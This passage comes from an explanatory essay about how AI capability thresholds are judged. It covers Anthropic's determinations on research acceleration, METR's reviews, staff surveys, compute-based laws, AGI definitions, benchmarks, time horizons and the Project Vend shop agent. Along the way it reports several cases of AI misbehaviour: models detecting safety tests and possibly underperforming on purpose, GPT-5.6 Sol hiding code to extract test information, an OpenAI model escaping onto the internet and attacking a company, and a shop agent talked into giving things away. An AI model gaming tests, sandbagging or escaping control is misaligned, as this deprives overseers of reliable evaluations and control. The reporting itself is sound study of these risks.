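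Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the main advances, who said AI had not helped them much. Anthropic acknowledged that this evidence was the hardest to substantiate publicly.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite and included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the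 threshold.

METR also placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes 2, much as the interval around an IQ of 72 includes 70. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.7 times the baseline (80% of the extra 0.9), though the policy does not require AI to account for the whole doubling.

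On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Its grounds, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the second route covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

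A good reason to allow expectations is that any measure of past progress comes with a delay; METR published its view of the July models nearly four months later. But a forecast is harder to check than a record. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models, the acceleration it expected from them, or when it would come. METR could not supply these details. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers catch up.

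The determination's practical effects are also unclear. Some of the planned measures were already under way, and Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications. Other duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. For instance, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only in expectation, the definition, read literally, may not cover any of its models yet.

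### Asking staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague

Before it relied on the index, Anthropic drew heavily on surveys of its own researchers. These surveys are AI's closest equivalent to the informant reports clinicians use. In 2025, none of the seven researchers it asked thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher's work.

The survey on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was more contentious. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Five did not choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that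 no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR (2026) externally reviewed the risk report that relied on this survey and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists further problems. The lowest answer option covered any chance from 0 to 49%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading described the capabilities as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR suggested neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for a chance below 1%.

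METR is only slightly worried about the follow-up, since it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic sent. But following up only with people who answered "likely" biases the count even without pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees truly think a replacement is likely, and that one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will answer "likely", of whom 3.2 mean it and 2.4 misread the question. Following up with only those people corrects the 2.4 mistaken answers but leaves a count of 3.2, which is below the true figure of 4. Following up with all 16 would give the correct count.

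For Claude Mythos Preview two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the last time, but it didn't hold one. It based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched the research. The automated tests no longer helped, because recent models had exceeded nearly all of the scores below which a model was considered safely under the threshold.

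Like a parent completing the Vineland, these employees had seen the system at work on ordinary days and knew how much help it needed. But an examiner asks a parent how often a child does a particular thing, whereas Anthropic asked its employees for a forecast about a hypothetical job after three months of improvements. That is more like asking a mother whether her son could live alone after some coaching. Clinicians are wary of guesses, and the most important answer here was a guess. All the informants also worked for the company that would bear the burden if the answer were yes.

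The more useful part of the survey was the list of weaknesses. Staff said that compared with an entry-level colleague, Mythos Preview was poor at managing a vague week-long task, understanding the organization's priorities and checking its own work. Each of these could become a rated item, such as whether the model usually, sometimes or never finishes a week-long task without correction. Anthropic also published examples of failures from internal use. In one, the model finished optimizing some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Such examples are informative, but the company chose them, and readers can't tell from them how often such failures happen.

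Anthropic separately asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, and the average answer was about four times. Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since experiments also need computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is log 2 ÷ log 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19, or about 1.3. METR's November estimate of AI's contribution was higher, at about 1.7 times, which suggests either that the models had improved a great deal in the meantime or that Anthropic's assumption was too pessimistic about how much productivity gains speed up progress.

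METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on the model's public use rather than on the survey. The public had been using the model for months, with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. This evidence of real-world performance was available only after release. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for making the decision had broken down.

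Even a reliable "no" would rule out only the first of Anthropic's two routes, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher certainly can't replace the whole research staff. The second route would remain open because, as METR argues, AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction, and progress might still speed up enormously.

### When a company can't rule a threshold out

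In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included software that blocks dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, though it had not determined that the model needed these protections. That doubt was enough to apply them under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, which allowed the weaker standard only for models "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

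This reverses the burden of proof in *Atkins* cases. Joseph Smith had to prove his disability, and on his test scores alone the chance that his true IQ was 70 or below was perhaps 6% to 15%. Under Anthropic's rule, a chance of that size would have been ample reason to act. The difference makes sense if a missed danger does far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. Safeguards are worth having when the chance of danger, multiplied by the harm they would prevent, exceeds the burden they impose. If the harm is 50 times the burden, any chance above 2% is enough. But the frameworks do not state how small a chance must be to rule a danger out, and a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can't show that the chance is as low as 2%.

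The ASL-3 protections have since become permanent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under them, and its current policy promises to maintain or improve them.

For research automation, by contrast, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February 2026 that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its overseers' work, and judged that risk "very low but not negligible". Crossing the threshold would have required such a report, among other things, but Anthropic did not adopt the expensive requirement, a higher level of security.

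Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the new version Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it less clearly supports another change, to the burden of proof. In 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far from a threshold. It now treats the research threshold as met "if we determine" that it is, so doubt about whether a model has reached it no longer has an automatic effect.

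The older approach is still in use elsewhere. Google DeepMind has a lower threshold for models that can evade basic oversight. A model reaches it when "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", which leads to periodic risk assessments. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. The definition of Critical has also caused confusion. In July, Fortune (2026) asked experts about an OpenAI model that had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. One thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of software flaw than the model had exploited. Another, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

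Companies will probably be unable to rule out capabilities more and more often, because the tests are running out of hard questions. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged the model likely unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and extra information from Anthropic. For the next model, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, who in effect served as an informant.

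### Why laws count computation

Legislators have mostly avoided these questions by basing thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

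Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate how many operations its training took. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

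Regulators have good reasons to base a threshold on the amount of computation used in training. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, so duties can apply before anyone uses the model. The figure doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone tests the model's abilities, so it is difficult to make a model appear less capable by testing it badly. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rule doesn't affect small companies.

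However, computation is an input to a model, so it can predict ability without measuring it, as parental income can for schoolchildren. The AI Act's preamble calls it one of several relevant approximations of capability. The prediction also gets worse with time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. California's law would not cover the later model, even though it would be just as capable.

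The European rule partly guards against this. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite the computation used to train it, and the European Commission can apply the rule to a model below the line, using criteria that include benchmark results and numbers of users. California's line works more like Florida's old IQ cutoff, because evidence of what a model can do doesn't change which side of the line it falls on.

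Past that line, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. This gives legal weight to documents that began as voluntary promises, without making their wording more precise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain how the company meets such laws, has risk tiers for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for AI that improves itself.

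### A wait before a stronger model builds the next

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal duty aimed at that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested that a lab with a model much stronger than its last should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If a lab built two such models a year, it would keep the newest out of its research for 120 to 180 days of each year. Progress would slow by less than that suggests, because the lab could keep using the previous model.

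The duty depends on what "much stronger" means, and existing policies contain few usable definitions. Anthropic promises extra analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, but doesn't specify how much more capable the model must be. Google DeepMind looks for "material increases in performance".

A multiple of training computation would be the easiest to verify, but it would miss improvements that come from better methods. Mythos Preview rose above Anthropic's earlier trend, and the company credited research by its staff. In 2024 Anthropic tried to cover both computation and methods by requiring new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which includes gains in efficiency. Estimating those gains requires data that the developer holds.

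A jump on a benchmark index would be a more direct measure of capability, but the index is least precise for the newest models, which are the ones the trigger would apply to. If the law required a wait after any 5-point gain over the previous model, a lab could also avoid the wait indefinitely by releasing models 3 points apart. The drafters could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, so the second 3-point step would trigger the wait.

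Real-world performance is the hardest of the three to use, because the best evidence that a model would greatly speed up research comes from using it for research for a few months, which the rule would postpone. Evaluators could use the 60 to 90 days to watch the model do other long projects, or to let it do AI research in a closed setting where nobody builds on the results.

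## The case for defining AGI by test scores

A rule that has to apply before a model's release can't wait for evidence from months of real use. Evaluators can run tests before release, and outsiders can repeat them later to check the results. For instance, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the organization ARC Prize independently tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

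Tests also let people compare systems that have never done the same job. Someone comparing a month of one system's legal work with a month of another's accounting would have no common scale. The research group Epoch AI puts successive models on a single scale based on tests, where GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later, scores 158.6. Epoch AI also gives most models an error range. The ranges for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months apart, mostly overlap, so the scale doesn't clearly separate them.

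A test is also easy to write into a rule, which can specify the test, its version, the tools a system may use, the number of attempts and the pass mark. And a test excludes circumstances unrelated to ability, such as missing files or a developer's decision to give its model away.

### Ten abilities from IQ research

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To score AI against that standard, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which underlies almost all the major IQ tests today.

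Psychologists developed the theory from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling the gist of a story, at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues choose ten broad abilities, give each one 10 points, and count a total of 100 as AGI. They divide each ability's points among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. An evaluator sets tasks for each narrow ability, such as repeating a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and awards the points.

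| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

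These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so there is no official score for any model as recent as Astra.

The definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. That is fine for research, but the parties to a contract would need to name the grader or fix the questions in advance.

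The equal weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51. The pass mark is debatable too. A score of 100 requires mastering everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. IQ scores avoid this problem because they compare people with one another.

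### Two systems with the same total

A system that gets 91% of the points for each of ten abilities would have the same total score, 91, as one that gets 100% for nine of them and 10% for long-term memory storage. The first would make occasional mistakes at everything, while the second would write and calculate flawlessly but forget most of its instructions by the next day. An employer might prefer the second for one-off questions and the first for any job that lasts a month.

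Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a total score of 90 but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the total itself. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. The generalized mean controls how far this can go. It raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root:

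M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, is the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati's overall score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Overall score |
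|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% on everything | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 100% on nine, 10% on one | 91 | 79 | 53 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

(The figures for the two GPT models are Fourati's, including an average of 58 for GPT-5 where the original paper has 57.)

The method separates the two imaginary systems, but it is fragile when a score is zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1,000 times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would roughly double, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. A minimum score for each ability would be easier to explain to a judge, and it would resemble Social Security's method, which rates most areas of functioning by their most limited part.

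Very few people have a profile like the second system's, because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence of a similar pattern in AI, from studies in which various capabilities correlate strongly with the computation used in training. But models can fit this pattern and still have profiles that are very uneven by human standards. GPT-5 equaled or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities, yet it got every point for mathematics and none for memory storage.

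### Potential, not deployment

Google DeepMind published its own cognitive framework for AGI in March 2026. An earlier paper by its researchers, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), lists six principles for defining AGI, one of which is to focus on "potential, not deployment". Under this principle, a system qualifies as AGI if it can demonstrably do the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody ever uses it outside the laboratory.

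Morris and colleagues argue that laws, social attitudes and safety concerns can all keep a capable system out of use. A definition based on how many workers AI has replaced would measure those obstacles along with the AI. They would give full credit to the teenager whose parents won't let her go out alone, if she could manage it, whereas the Vineland gives her 0.

The principle suits safety rules that have to apply before release, but it is weaker for payments. If a contract shares out the money that AGI earns, there is no money to share while regulators keep the system off the market.

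Another of Morris and colleagues' six principles is that tests should use realistic tasks that people value, even when these are harder to grade automatically than the usual benchmarks. They also concede that a system may do worse in use than its test results suggest. For example, they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people found it too hard to write good instructions for it. So although they reject deployment as a requirement, they want tests that approximate deployed performance.

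Morris and colleagues define levels that compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and an Exceptional one reaches the 99th. The 100-point score lacks this human comparison. But they deliberately offer no benchmark and hesitate to fix the share of tasks a system must pass. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks. This makes the test hard to memorize, but a company that wanted to delay a finding of AGI could keep proposing tasks until the system failed some.

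### Claims that AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current systems already have general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar claim in 2023, because the chatbots of the day could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough, and that a model that can write code and do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough to qualify. They rated the leading models of 2023 as "Emerging" AGI, one level below "Competent". Although their 2025 update kept that rating, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

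In September 2026 two executives claimed that Astra was AGI. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The psychologist Gary Marcus responded to Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on at least eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

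The AGI Society also asks which system the claim is about. OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra then helped formalize and verify it. A company can have several systems that together do almost everything on a list while no single one does, so a trigger needs to specify whether that counts.

Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Someone who requires only breadth can say that AGI arrived years ago, while someone who also requires full marks for long-term memory can say that the same system falls short. Under a test-based definition, both have to state which abilities and scores they require, though that doesn't settle who is right.

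### What a human test measures in a machine

Morris and colleagues caution that tests from human psychology may not be valid for machines. A psychologist can infer something about a person's memory from their ability to repeat a long list of digits, because the two are correlated in people. But a language model can have the whole list in its input text. GPT-5 got full marks for textual working memory and zero for storing new information long term.

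Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one can't hide a weakness in another. They call some workarounds "capability contortions", such as giving a model a very long text in place of lasting memory, or having it search a database for facts it can't reliably recall. In their view, these workarounds make a model look more general than it is and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

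A clinician scoring the Vineland would see it differently, since people who manage with their own checklist count as independent. By that standard, a model that gets the work done by writing and consulting its own notes remembers well enough. Morris and colleagues would probably agree, since another of their principles is to judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. The choice matters for a trigger because a memory workaround could be worth up to 10 points under one reading and nothing under the other.

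Test conditions raise a similar problem. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and returns its moves. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between moves. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the software for the higher score. That seems too harsh if the adapter only kept the model's own reasoning available, which is more like letting someone keep their scratch paper than helping them with the answers. Still, a contract that set the pass mark at 80% without specifying the harness would have left it unclear whether Astra had passed, which could have led to a lawsuit.

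### Leaked answers and exhausted tests

A model may also have seen the answers during training. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes "juice" their scores by training on material very similar or identical to the test. Suppose a model has memorized 30% of the answers and can solve 60% of the other questions. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. If the memorized questions are no easier than the rest and an evaluator rewords every question so that memory no longer helps, the score should drop to about 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this kind of check. Test makers can also keep questions private, but then others have to trust the test makers.

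Even an uncontaminated test can stop being useful because models get too good at it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. Astra's 62.7% followed within months. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, have crossed out the sentence on their website saying that people outperform every model they have tested. (Their human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine participants, so small differences from it never meant much.)

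Saturation is a serious problem for anyone tracking progress, because a test can't rank models that all score 99%. It matters less for a threshold, which only has to separate the systems above it from those below. The bigger danger is that crossing the threshold means less than the people who set it expected. Suppose two companies had agreed, when the best-known models scored under 1%, that 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would count as AGI. Astra would have met that condition with either harness, even though ARC Prize cautions that saturating the test is not proof of AGI.

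Using several tests only partly reduces the risk of relying on one. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, so the result would depend largely on which of these tests were chosen.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks reward a model for getting hard questions right once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models get easy questions right. Its benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

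Eighteen models answered the questions. On a single try, the best five got 96% to 98% right. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Small error rates add up quickly in work with many steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete four steps without a mistake 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and twenty steps only 54% of the time. A system that checks its own work can do better, and one that repeats the same misunderstanding will make correlated errors.

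The benchmark probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to a person. But the results weaken the common objection that tests capture only a system's best performance. Evaluators can get closer to typical performance by asking each question several times and counting every failure. The benchmark can't measure how a system handles a long task, because each question needs only one reply.

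### Models that recognize a test

People taking an IQ test know they are being tested, and psychologists want them to try their best. This awareness is more of a problem when evaluators want to know how an AI system will behave outside tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognize when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a broader weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems.

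Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's recognition that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator examines the model's internal states during a behavioral test, and a judge then rates whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, recognition changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

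Those tests measured conduct. On a test of ability, recognizing the test does no harm as long as the model tries its best, and it might even help. The risk is that a model recognizes the test and deliberately does badly, as a prisoner facing execution might. Evaluators can't check a model's school records as they could a prisoner's, but they can compare its scores with its predecessor's and investigate any unexplained drop. This comparison would miss a model that held back just enough to match the old scores.

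## Measuring what AI systems do in sustained real work

A model that recognizes a test may act differently in ordinary use, and the most direct way to find out is to watch it work. Studies that do this vary in realism. The simplest give AI systems copies of office tasks. Others use freelance projects that clients once paid for, or leave an AI agent in charge of a shop or a research project. Company records of what staff hand over to AI, and how often they have to step in, are the closest equivalent to a parent's observations of a child at home.

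### Office tasks graded by experts

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) is a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and video editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task calls for a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led, matching or beating the expert in about 48% of comparisons, while GPT-5 did so in about 39%. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

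The graders know what good work in their field looks like. But the model gets all the files and instructions at the start and submits one product at the end, so it never has to clarify a vague request or respond to a client who wants changes. A win rate also counts a slightly dull memo and a dangerous nursing plan as equal losses.

Epoch AI tried something similar with its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the points on a grading rubric. This score doesn't measure how many jobs they finished,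 because an article with a good structure, clean charts and a false conclusion could earn many of the points and still be unpublishable. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" do its work.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizons put a number on difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and 12 models, and METR has since enlarged the set. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. The measurement has four steps:

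1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, and takes an average of their successful times as the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, with tools but no human help.
3. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

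The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The choice of 50% matters a lot. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a 3-hour task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

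Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes late that year, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The method is running out of long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. Cheating has also become a problem, and METR (2026) detected more of it from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate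 submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts attempts in which it cheated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) adds, in the rest of its title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR explains that a horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the human. The people METR times are also new to the project, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new contractor and perhaps much less for someone who knows the code. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people share the graph widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects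 the claim that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic measure of success.

A 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks, and the chance on an individual task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could therefore have tried a task from the second group six times without success.

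### Projects that clients paid for

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from experienced freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average and cost about $630 each. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and no help. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

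The best agent at the time, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Common failures included corrupted files, missing parts and amateur-quality work. Those agents date from 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

The comparison with GDPval is more lasting. GPT-5 matched or beat experts on about 39% of GDPval's comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Both sets of tasks come from paid work and rely on human judges, but the freelance projects were longer, and many needed video or 3D models, while GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents. A contract that referred to "real economic tasks" without naming them could have fitted either result.

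### A shop run by an AI agent

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon's staff did the physical work, such as filling the shelves. The accounts showed how the shop was doing, so nobody needed a rubric. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop started with $1,000 and fell below $800.

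Much of the trouble came from the customers. They talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, and then into letting other people use the discounts. It also gave some items away. After someone asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discounts but was offering them again within days.

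A second phase later in 2025 went much better, and most weeks were profitable. Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for tracking customers and costs, made it follow a checklist before quoting prices, and added a second agent as its manager. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic gave a lot of the credit to the tools and procedures, which a clinician would have to classify as either equipment or help.

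The agent was still too trusting. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price until someone mentioned that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* ran their own version of the shop and persuaded the agent to drop its prices to zero and order a games console as a promotion. Office staff tried to deceive Claudius almost constantly, which exposed a weakness that a month with polite customers might have missed.

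### Inventing a training method

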